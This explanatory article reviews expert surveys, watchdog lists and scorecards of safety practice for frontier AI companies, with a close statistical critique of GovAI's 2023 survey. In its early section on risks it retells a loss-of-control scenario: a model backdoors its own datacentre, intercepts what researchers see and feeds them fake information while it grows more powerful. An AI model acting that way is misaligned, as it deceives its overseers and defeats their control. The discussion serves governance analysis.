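# Expert surveys and watchdog checklists of best practice for frontier AI developers

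## What the surveys, lists and scorecards set out to do

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Since 2023, researchers and watchdog groups outside these companies have described what a responsible developer would do, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or protecting it from theft. Some polled experts, some published lists of recommended actions, and some graded companies by name. The usefulness of their work depends on how they produced it, what they left out, and whether a real company, with rivals and investors, could follow the recommendations.

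### The companies and the risks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best models on a broad set of benchmarks. A company that doesn't improve its models can therefore drop out of the category. The definition includes firms that significantly extend an existing frontier model, for example by training it further, but excludes firms that only build products on one.

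Older documents, such as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), refer to "AGI labs" instead of frontier AI developers. That paper, which reports an expert survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, uses the term for organisations whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It also includes Microsoft and Meta, which did similar research without quite the same stated goal, so the two terms cover much the same companies.

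The main risks in these documents are misuse, loss of control and theft. Misuse is when a person uses a model to do serious harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the most common scenarios in those policies. A typical fear is that a model could help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon.

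Loss of control happens when an AI system pursues goals that its developer did not intend and escapes human oversight, which can happen without a malicious user. Zach Stein-Perlman relays one such story in *What AI companies should do*, published on AI Lab Watch, the website he founded. A model that writes code for its own datacentre adds a backdoor and gains full access to the computers there. It can then intercept what the human researchers type and see. The researchers carry on for a month, unaware that some of what they see is fake, while the model becomes more powerful.

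That story could happen without the company ever releasing the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is past development and doing real work, such as writing the company's code or running its experiments. It often has fewer safeguards and more access than the public version. Companies commonly use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to launch training runs. Outsiders see very little of this because a system with no customers produces no user reports or press reviews. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be deployed internally first.

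Thieves would target a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that in effect are the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Stein-Perlman adds that if rivals can steal the leading model, the leading company can no longer slow down without losing its lead.

Brundage and colleagues would add harms that come from how people live with AI, such as addiction to it. Most of what follows is about the other three.

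### Why outsiders wrote the lists

In the spring of 2023, companies were putting powerful new models into products with millions of users, and there was no industry standard for doing so safely. Schuett and colleagues wrote that best practices "have not yet emerged", and they knew of no independent effort to create any for organisations trying to build AGI. In related projects, the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and civil society together, had begun work on shared protocols for large models, and other researchers were adapting a general risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The European Union was still debating whether and how its AI Act should cover general-purpose systems.

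Many ideas for AI companies had been published, but they were scattered. Stein-Perlman's reading list *Ideas for AI labs*, last updated in July 2023, includes dozens of papers and blog posts on subjects from bug bounties to mergers between labs. It includes a 2022 statement of best practices by three AI companies and an article on what AI companies can do by Holden Karnofsky, whose blog, Cold Takes, urged them to prioritise security and avoid hype. Stein-Perlman also mentions a private list on information security, which he says has little about what labs should do. He called the GovAI survey the best collection of ideas available.

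Leaving the job to the companies creates a conflict of interest, even though they know their own systems best and some had already proposed practices. A company that judges whether its model is safe enough to release loses money if it decides the model isn't. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks, or to approve a model early, to keep the launch on schedule.

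Brundage and colleagues propose third-party audits, in which an outside body examines a model or a whole company. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including staff interviews and records of how the company makes decisions. GovAI's earlier survey asked about audits of models and audits of a company's governance as separate practices. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing depends on a meaningful set of standards, so someone has to write those before either kind of audit can work.

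Outsiders without special access, however, can see only part of the organisations they write about, because much of what matters for safety is confidential, some of it for good reason.

### Three kinds of document

The differences between a survey, a recommendation list and a scorecard are easiest to see by following one practice through all three. GovAI uses "practice" to mean a policy, process or organisational structure meant to reduce risk. One example is the dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for instance by aiding a cyberattack.

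A survey measures how strongly experts agree with given statements. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that AGI labs should test models for dangerous capabilities, such as being open to misuse, manipulating people or seeking power. *New Survey*, their June 2023 summary, gives the full wording. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answer was 1.9. A company can learn from this that these experts want testing, but not which tests to run or what to do after a bad result. Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, so citing the average cannot settle an argument with someone who disagrees.

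A recommendation list starts from one author's view of the risks and turns it into actions, without scores. Stein-Perlman's entry on the same practice is much more specific. He wants companies to:

- test before deployment, so that the results can affect the decision;
- work from threat models, meaning accounts of how the harm would actually come about;
- try hard to draw out everything the model can do, since a lazy test makes a model look safer than it is;
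- publish the tests and their results, and give outside evaluators good access.

Once a model might have dangerous capabilities, Stein-Perlman suggests that the company keep the weights on its own servers and watch for suspicious users. The post is detailed, but the reader must trust one person's judgement. He subtitled it "Some rough ideas" and wrote that he mostly did not justify the actions in it.

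A scorecard rates named companies using evidence about them. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts read companies' technical documents, research papers, benchmark results and answers to a questionnaire. The panel ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations, while the institute told xAI that its testing had "gaping holes". Scorecards rate companies on criteria, which the institute calls indicators. A criterion's weight is the share of the total score it contributes. Two graders who agree on every fact about a company can still give it different totals if they weight the criteria differently.

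Every scorecard is based on a list of recommendations, even if the list isn't published separately, because nobody can grade a company without first deciding what it ought to do. Stein-Perlman described collecting actions for labs, then evaluating some labs against them. A company that objects to its grade may be disputing the evidence or the recommendations, and better evidence only answers the first objection.

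### From company experiment to law

Schuett and colleagues offered a simple model of how a practice becomes law:

1. Different companies experiment with ways of governing themselves.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. Those practices inform the bodies that set standards.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

They meant their survey mainly for step 2, because agreement among experts is one sign that a practice deserves to spread. They hoped standard-setters and regulators would use the results too. They warned that the steps often happen in parallel.

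A recommendation list mainly serves step 1, by giving a company something to try. It can also propose candidates for step 2 before any company has tested them. A scorecard serves step 2 through publicity. When the Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was one of the graders, said that such projects could highlight emerging best practices and push competitors to adopt them. The index also aimed to help the public tell genuine safety measures from "empty claims". None of these documents is binding, so they can influence steps 3 and 4 only if standard-setters or legislators choose to borrow from them.

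The model fits the history of the safety framework fairly well. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. It might state, for example, that a model able to help a novice build a biological weapon needs stronger security before the company deploys it. According to METR, which introduced the concept in 2023, the first such company policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. At least twelve companies had published one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI.

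Laws soon followed. Kwon and Casper date the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to July 2025, California's SB 53 to September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act to December 2025. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The move from first experiment to statute took about two years. Step 3 is hard to find in this sequence, unless the EU code counts, since it explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act.

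A survey can only measure support for the practices its designers think to include, and none of the fifty statements in GovAI's survey describes a safety framework. Several cover parts of one, such as pausing when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Companies began to publish safety frameworks a few months after the survey closed, and legislators later required them.

### The main documents in order

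GovAI ran its survey from 26 April to 8 May 2023 and published the paper that month. AI Lab Watch followed on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes it as a one-man project with no funding or institution. Stein-Perlman's original goal had involved getting attention, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to get it. He told one commenter that a version designed for the public would have more widely agreeable criteria, a credible organisation to promote it and recognisable experts to do the scoring. He expected someone else to make one soon.

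In October 2024 he published *What AI companies should do*, which has no scores. On 11 December the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released something close to the project he had predicted. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, seven experts graded six companies.

Stein-Perlman rebuilt his scorecard from scratch in May 2025 and announced it with little enthusiasm for its numbers. "I mostly see it as a collection of information", he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). The institute has stood by its grades, publishing further editions in July and December 2025 and a fourth, covering nine companies, in July 2026.

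### Acting alone and acting together

All of these surveys, lists and scorecards raise the question of what a company's competitors will do. A company acts unilaterally when it takes a step whatever its competitors do. Companies coordinate when they take a step together, by agreement or because the law requires it. A safeguard that is sensible as a coordinated step can seriously harm a company that adopts it alone, because that company may lose ground to rivals that skip it. If the careful company falls far enough behind, less careful ones decide how the technology develops.

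Stein-Perlman is unusually explicit that he wrote his list for a responsible company acting alone. He claimed that the gain in safety was worth the loss in competitiveness, and noted that "in coordinated action you can accept more costs". Brundage and colleagues see the same difficulty with audits. Audits have some benefits even if only a few companies take part, but those companies bear the expense, and the public is still exposed to risks from companies that don't.

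The GovAI survey did not let respondents specify whether they meant a pause by one company or by the whole industry. Its statement on pausing reads, in full, that AGI labs "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and respondents backed it strongly, with an average of 1.6. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing conditions that depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

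## How the 2023 expert survey tested fifty practices

Schuett and colleagues reported that experts agreed, on average, with all fifty practices in GovAI's survey. This gives some support to anyone who cites expert consensus for a rule on, say, outside audits, but the support is limited, mainly because agreeing with the statements committed respondents to very little. A secondary finding, about how company staff differ from other experts, also conflicts with the numbers in the paper's appendix.

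### Who answered

The authors chose the experts themselves. They listed the relevant sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society, and others, including government and consulting firms), picked organisations within each sector and people within each organisation, and then added some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by signs such as publications and job roles, and also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part.

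Researchers call this a purposive sample. It makes sense in a field small enough that someone can name most of the leading people. But the percentages describe only these respondents, not AI experts in general, because the sample wasn't drawn at random from a larger group.

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people and 51 replied, a response rate of 55.4%, which is high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers. Twenty-five of the 51 (49%) worked at an AGI lab, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits. Nobody reported working for a government. Respondents could tick more than one sector, and the appendix wrongly gives the labs' share of the sample as 43.9% because it divides 25 by the 57 sectors ticked instead of by the 51 people.

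Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one gave Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, although some of the 18 anonymous respondents may have worked there. The field is small, and the named respondents include Holden Karnofsky, who had published his own advice to AI companies, and Robert Trager of GovAI itself.

Forty-one of the 92 people invited did not reply, and those who disliked the project may have been more likely to ignore the email. The most popular practices would still have majority support even if all 41 opposed them. For example, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should commission third-party audits of their models, and those 50 are 54% of everyone invited. Support for the average practice would fall to about 47% under the same assumption.

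The choice of whom to invite matters more. The paper concedes that its list probably favoured people the researchers already knew, and that it leaned strongly towards people with a track record in AGI safety and governance. Researchers who think the whole subject overblown are unlikely to have such a record, so the method tended to leave sceptics out. It also left out most specialists from other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, whom the paper suggests including next time. It's not obvious how those specialists would have changed the results, since a nuclear safety engineer, for example, might find the fifty practices too weak.

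### The fifty statements

The statements came from what individual labs already did, what labs had said they would do, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. The survey opened with definitions of terms such as "AGI lab". Respondents then rated each statement from −2 to 2, with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree" and 1 for "somewhat agree", or chose "I don't know". Thirty statements required an answer and twenty were optional. At the end, respondents could name practices they thought were missing, and together they suggested another fifty.

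The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Someone who rated all fifty statements in that time spent at most 13 seconds on each, long enough to react to an idea but not to think through how it would work.

The survey's statements were short and general. One reads, in full, "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." It doesn't specify who would choose the auditor, what the auditor could see, or whether the lab could release the model after a bad report. Another, "AGI labs should implement state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques", is hard to oppose. A third is that "a significant fraction" of a lab's employees should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities, with no figure given.

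The survey's statements were deliberately general, to capture the main point of each idea briefly. They also didn't specify timing, so a respondent who thought labs should have intelligence-agency levels of security now could give the same answer as one who thought they should have it when AGI is close.

Small differences in wording probably affected some scores. One statement said that labs "should strongly consider" releasing models only through an API, which lets customers use a model without having a copy of it, while the other statements said that labs should act. It averaged 1.2, and the authors suspect that it would have scored lower with the standard wording. The statement on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risk, named two existing frameworks as examples. Thirteen of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know", more than for any other statement, and the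 authors think many of them had not heard of the frameworks. That fits the sample, which included many AI governance specialists but few people who manage risk in large firms.

The survey team also ran a one-hour online workshop on 5 May, three days before the survey closed, to discuss how best practices could develop and what the obstacles were. They invited the same 92 people as for the survey and reminded the 21 who came to fill it in. Some respondents may therefore have answered after hearing their colleagues' views, but because the answers were anonymous, nobody can tell whether the workshop influenced them.

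### What the respondents agreed on

The average score across the fifty statements was 1.39, a little closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of those who answered agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. For 49 of the fifty statements, more than half of respondents agreed, and for 28, more than half strongly agreed.

Seven practices reached 98% agreement, which here means 50 people out of 51:

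- assessing risks before deployment;
- testing for dangerous capabilities;
- third-party audits of models;
- safety restrictions on how people can use a model;
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws;
- monitoring deployed systems and their uses;
- reviewing research internally for potential harms before publishing it.

The table gives a few of the results in more detail. Its percentages include people who answered "I don't know", but its averages do not.

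| Practice | Average | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed | Didn't know | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 51 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Pausing if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | 92.2% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0% | 51 |
| Enterprise risk management | 1.00 | 56.9% | 11.8% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 51 |
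| Treating internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | 77.8% | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 36 |
| Letting other labs' researchers scrutinise models | 0.72 | 59.0% | 7.7% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 39 |
| Avoiding jumps in capability | 0.64 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42.1% | 28.9% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 38 |

The last row is the only practice without majority support, and it's a good one for seeing how the numbers work. Of the 38 people who answered, 4 strongly agreed that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, and 12 somewhat agreed. Eleven were neutral, 4 somewhat disagreed, 1 strongly disagreed and 6 didn't know. The 16 who agreed make up 42.1% of the 38. To get the average, the authors dropped the 6 who didn't know and divided the total score by the remaining 32:

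(4 × 2 + 12 × 1 + 11 × 0 − 4 × 1 − 1 × 2) ÷ 32 = 14 ÷ 32 = 0.44

The practice lacked a majority, but only 5 people disagreed with it. Of the 32 who gave an opinion, counting "neutral" as one, half agreed.

The low score could mean that respondents saw little value in warning competitors, or that they thought labs would never do it. Against the second explanation, Schuett and colleagues point out that OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude, which might suggest that labs already warned each other, though they admit it may have been a coincidence. Even if it wasn't, the timing is weak evidence of a warning, because a company that learns of a rival's launch date may hurry to match it.

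Enterprise risk management shows how "I don't know" answers can lower a practice's agreement percentage. Overall, 56.9% of respondents agreed with the practice, and only 3 people disagreed. Among the 38 who gave a rating, 76% agreed. The low overall percentage mostly reflects unfamiliarity with the practice.

Four of the five lowest-scoring statements were optional, and only 36 to 39 of the 51 respondents answered each of them, so about a quarter of the sample did not rate the most contested practices. Only 36 respondents also rated the statement about treating internal deployments like external ones, for instance by assessing the risks before staff start using a model to write code. Their average was just under "somewhat agree".

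The order at the top of the list means very little. The scale stops at 2, and nearly everyone rated these practices close to that, so no favourite could stand out. With 51 respondents, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.8 to 2 for risk assessment, in first place, and about 1.6 to 1.9 for red teaming, in fifth. These intervals treat the respondents as a random sample, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. A lab should not conclude that experts want risk assessment more than red teaming, but it could conclude that they want either of them more than they want labs to notify each other, which has an interval of about 0.1 to 0.8.

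### Did people at the labs agree more?

In their public summary, Schuett and colleagues made a claim that the published numbers do not support. They wrote that "experts closest to the technology" appeared to agree most with the practices. They reported an average of 1.54 for people from AGI labs, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, and called the labs' lead over both other groups statistically significant. This would be useful to know if true, since one might expect company staff to resist practices that cost their employers money.

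The survey compared groups of respondents using a Mann-Whitney U test. The test pairs every score from the first group with every score from the second and counts how often the first group's score is higher, with ties counting as half. This count, U, can't exceed the number of pairs. With one score per person, 25 lab respondents and 13 from civil society would make 25 × 13 = 325 pairs. The reported U for that comparison is 1,106,715, so the test must have pooled every rating that each person gave.

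Pooling makes the result look far more certain than it is. The 25 lab respondents gave about 1,119 scored ratings, and the test treats those as if they came from 1,119 separate people. But someone inclined to answer "strongly agree" will do so repeatedly, so a handful of enthusiasts in one group can produce a tiny p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the groups were alike). The test should have compared the 25 lab respondents' average ratings with the other group's 13.

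Even with pooling, the reported U is impossible for the groups described. If all 25 lab respondents and all 13 civil society respondents had answered all fifty statements, there would be 1,250 lab ratings and 650 civil society ratings. U can't exceed the number of pairs between them, which is 812,500. The reported figure is more than a third higher, and the true maximum is lower still because many people skipped optional statements.

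The group sizes are also unclear. The paper's main text gives 13 people each for academia and civil society, while an appendix table gives 11 for each. The smaller numbers may come from assigning each person to a single sector, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Accidentally comparing the labs with everyone else wouldn't account for the reported figure either. The appendix implies about 895 scored ratings for everyone else, and 1,119 × 895 is about 1.0 million, which is still too low. Perhaps the software counted blank or "I don't know" answers as ratings. The code and survey data are public, but respondents' sectors were withheld to protect their anonymity, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

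The reported sector averages don't match the appendix either. Schuett and colleagues list each sector's average for each of the fifty statements there, and the mean of those fifty averages is about 1.42 for the labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. Academia therefore ranks first, just ahead of the labs, whereas the paper ranks it last. Weighting each statement by the number of lab respondents who rated it raises the labs' figure only to 1.44, well below the reported 1.54.

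None of this affects the main results, which are based on simple counts that anyone can check against the appendix. But nobody should rely on the claim about sectors until it is corrected or explained.

Separate tests on each statement found no significant difference between sectors for any practice, but this is weak evidence that the sectors agreed. The analysis rightly corrected for running many tests at once. With fifty tests, the correction requires the strongest result to have a p-value of 0.001 or lower, and groups this small would rarely produce one even if they really disagreed.

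Some of the gaps between groups look worth a second survey. Lab respondents rated pausing when dangerous capabilities appear 1.36 on average, compared with 1.91 for respondents from both academia and civil society. For notifying a government body before deployment, the averages were 0.55 for lab respondents, 1.00 for civil society and 1.45 for academia. Lab respondents were much keener than the others on letting rival labs' researchers scrutinise a model, with an average of 1.22 compared with 0.33 for academia and 0.17 for civil society. Lab staff may prefer checks by their peers to checks by the state, and may be less willing than outsiders to stop work. But only 18 lab respondents and 12 others rated scrutiny by rival labs, so a few different answers could shrink that gap considerably.

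### The Unjournal's objections

Two years later, two outside evaluators reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, mainly in economics and quantitative social science. According to Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, both rated it highly and found it valuable for policy, though the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. Their objections concern how much can be concluded from the results.

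The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists among the paper's key limitations that the sample might be tilted towards people who already favoured strict safety norms. The evaluator saw the large share of lab staff as part of the problem, which is less obvious because lab staff also have a commercial reason to object to expensive safeguards. But the survey team looked for people with a record in safety or governance, both at the labs and elsewhere. The lab respondents therefore probably represent the colleagues who would carry out these practices much better than the executives who would have to pay for them or delay a launch.

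The second evaluator suspected the survey was circular, because Schuett and colleagues took some statements from what labs already did or planned to do and then reported that people from labs agreed with them. The ranking gives this some support. According to Schuett and colleagues, labs in early 2023 were already assessing risks before deployment and running red teams. OpenAI had let an outside group test GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities and had announced plans for third-party audits. All of these are among the five highest-rated practices. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any lab had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, and those practices had average ratings of 1.3 to 1.4.

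An innocent explanation is also possible, because labs may have started with the practices that experts considered most important. The survey can't show which explanation is right. As the evaluator suggested, a published rule for choosing the statements would have made this easier to judge.

A more serious objection is that respondents rated each statement on its own, so they could agree with all fifty without giving anything up. *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* quotes the first evaluator, who asked whether people would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a release. The answer is unknown because the survey didn't include this question. It is the main question for a company, since many managers who would accept an audit that takes a weekend would object to one that takes three months while a competitor launches.

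The last objection is to the paper's policy conclusion that its findings "suggest that AGI labs need to improve their risk management practices". An evaluator could not see how this followed from the results, and it doesn't follow from the survey alone. Respondents said only what labs should do, so their answers don't show whether labs were already doing it. The paper's account of what labs were doing came from a search of public information, and it may well have been correct. But the survey offers little reason to single out risk management. The paper urged labs to consider a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, an internal audit team and enterprise risk management, and none of the four scored above the survey's average of 1.39.

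### What agreement in principle is worth

"Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance" had already acknowledged the main criticism, that the abstract wording had probably raised agreement, and called the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug". The survey was meant to find out first which general practices had broad support, and to leave the details to later work. The paper asked readers to take the answers as views on the overall idea of each practice, with the "why", "how" and "when" still open.

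Leaving out details was a reasonable way to start, since a survey that specified every detail would have been too long for busy people to finish, but it limits what can be concluded from the results. The headline finding, that 98% of respondents agreed labs "should" do something, is stated without this caveat. The second evaluator, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*, warned that agreement "could indicate a host of different things" and wanted the stated results to reflect this.

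"Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance" also uses vagueness to explain opposite results. It says that vague statements probably raised agreement overall, but suggests that releasing models in stages or only through an API may have scored lower than "appropriate safety restrictions" because the lower-scoring statements were too general. It seems more likely that they scored lower because they were more specific. A respondent can support appropriate restrictions whatever they are, but may have a particular reason to dislike releasing models only through an API. If so, support for many of the top practices would fall once someone spelled them out.

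Non-experts also agree with general safety proposals. In Verasight's opinion poll *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of US adults supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The experts' 98% for third-party audits is higher, but the questions differ, and the poll asked about a requirement, which is a stronger demand than "should". The experts' near-unanimity therefore probably reflects the question more than their knowledge of AI. Their expertise may have mattered more for the practices that split them, such as sharing a model with rival labs before release.

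The survey still makes it hard for a lab to refuse all outside audits on the ground that specialists dispute the basic idea. Only one of the 51 respondents disagreed with it, and nearly half of the 51 worked at labs. A regulator can use the survey to decide which practices to develop first and which would need more argument, but not to determine how much access an auditor needs, how long a lab should wait for the results, or whether the audit would reduce the risk. Nor can a regulator use it to set the share of staff who should work on safety. Respondents gave 1.7 to having "a significant fraction" of employees do so, and a lab with 5% of its staff on safety could cite that score as easily as a lab with 40%.

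## Later surveys on effectiveness, feasibility and thresholds

Studies after GovAI's 2023 survey asked experts which measures would reduce which risks, what limits should trigger action, and how much danger would remain after reasonable precautions. Support for outside scrutiny remained fairly strong, but experts agreed much less on what should force a company to stop.

### Which measures experts expect to work

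Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that providers of large models could take. They drew the measures from a literature review and refined the list after 15 people at a June 2024 workshop rated an earlier version containing 37 measures. The respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk covered by the EU's AI Act. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

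The table shows the percentage of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that each measure would be effective. The first three rows are the measures singled out in the paper, and the last three are those with the lowest average ratings.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination | In experts' top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
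| Third-party audits before deployment | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% |
| Capability restrictions | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Harmlessness training | 37% | 37% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Registering large training runs in advance | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% | 18% |
| Unlearning techniques | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Incident reporting here means disclosing accidents, near misses and security threats to the people who need to know. Many respondents compared it to the reporting systems used in aviation. Incident reporting had the highest average rating, but audits appeared in more top tens. If respondents had chosen their ten at random from the 27 measures, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the lists. Audits appeared in 64%, which shows a clear preference, while capability restrictions appeared in 41%, which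 is close to chance.

The paper's distinction between its top three measures and the rest is less clear. It reports that the top three had more than 60% agreement in every risk area and appeared in more than 40% of top-ten lists, but whistleblower protections and outside checks of a company's testing methods also met both conditions.

Asking about particular risks revealed differences that asking only whether developers should adopt a measure would have hidden. Three-quarters of respondents thought that restricting a model's capabilities would reduce CBRN risks, but only a third thought it would reduce bias. All respondents rated all four areas, including those outside their own field. Only 12 of the 76 were CBRN specialists, so the CBRN figures mostly reflect the opinions of non-specialists.

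The instructions probably affected the ranking too. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. In written comments, experts worried that auditors would lack independence and standard methods, and that companies assessing their own models would lean towards releasing them. The assumptions excluded most of these problems from the ratings. They made less difference to the rating of unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, because its main problem is that the science is immature. Outside scrutiny might have a smaller lead if respondents had rated audits as companies actually conduct them.

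All of these ratings are experts' forecasts of effectiveness, not measurements of reduced harm. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described the overall effectiveness of safeguards as uncertain.

### Technical feasibility and affordability

According to Uuk and colleagues, at least 91% of experts thought that each measure was technically feasible. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey did not ask about feasibility separately. "Not feasible" was an answer option for the effectiveness question, meant for cases where the science was not mature enough to implement a measure robustly. Uuk and colleagues counted everyone who gave any other answer, including "I don't know", as believing the measure feasible.

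About 8% of respondents chose "not feasible" for unlearning, so the paper counts the other 92% as thinking it feasible. However, in each risk area, 25% to 30% answered "I don't know" when asked whether it worked. The 24 experts who commented on feasibility were more doubtful. They considered unlearning too new to be reliable, and some doubted that anyone could usefully assess a model's risks before training it.

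Technical feasibility is about whether anyone knows how to carry out a measure, so even a well-measured feasibility score would be little help in judging whether the measure is commercially practical for a company. That depends on how much money, time and business the company would lose by adopting it, and on whether its rivals face the same losses.

One of the 27 measures would have a third party set limits on risk or capability that trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. According to the paper, 97% of experts thought this feasible. Stopping a training run requires no scientific advance, but it could be one of the most expensive things a company ever does. A reliable unlearning method, by contrast, is hard to invent but might be cheap to use.

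Assuming that the law requires every measure also removes most of the competitive problem, because rivals must comply too. This made sense for researchers who wanted to inform the EU's rules, but it means that a high rating for audits is better evidence for requiring them of every company than for one company adopting them alone. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, and the paper acknowledges that it may have missed industry views on practical implementation.

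Holding back a model until its safeguards are ready becomes more expensive when a competitor speeds up, even though it is no harder technically. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the capabilities race had become "more extreme".

### Where experts split on thresholds

A threshold is a point, set in advance, beyond which a developer must take further precautions. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds on the same scale as the 2023 survey, from −2 to 2. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025. The researchers invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024 and 116 finished. They also ran a public consultation from July to October, which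 had 45 participants.

The survey distinguished four types of threshold:

- a training compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act;
- a capability threshold, based on what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate for it;
- a red line, based on a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards;
- a risk threshold, based on the probability and severity of harm.

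Respondents agreed most strongly on the general qualities of a good threshold. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify it (average score 1.56) and governments to be able to enforce it (1.46). They also agreed that conflicts of interest could distort how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), even temporarily until governments take over (−1.03), which is roughly how the voluntary safety frameworks began. Letting governments set them alone scored higher, but still below zero (−0.42). Having panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people set them averaged 1.08.

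Agreement was weaker on how to choose the limits. For risk thresholds, respondents gave similar, lukewarm support to relying on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Respondents overall agreed about equally that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22) and that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes such thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.23). The average response was 0.00 on whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment.

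Companies' safety frameworks have a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

The statement that some thresholds should use training compute divided respondents most, with a mean of 0.28 and the largest standard deviation in the survey, 0.97. The division was real but fairly mild, since the standard deviation would have been 1 if half of the respondents had somewhat agreed and half had somewhat disagreed. Training compute is easy to measure, outsiders can check it, and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. But more efficient training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed limit may soon miss dangerous models.

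Part of the disagreement was about the purpose of compute thresholds. Respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20), and moderately supported using it to identify systems that need a closer look (0.68). The public consultation showed a similar pattern, with 26 participants wanting compute thresholds alongside other kinds of threshold, three considering them sufficient alone, and four strongly opposing them.

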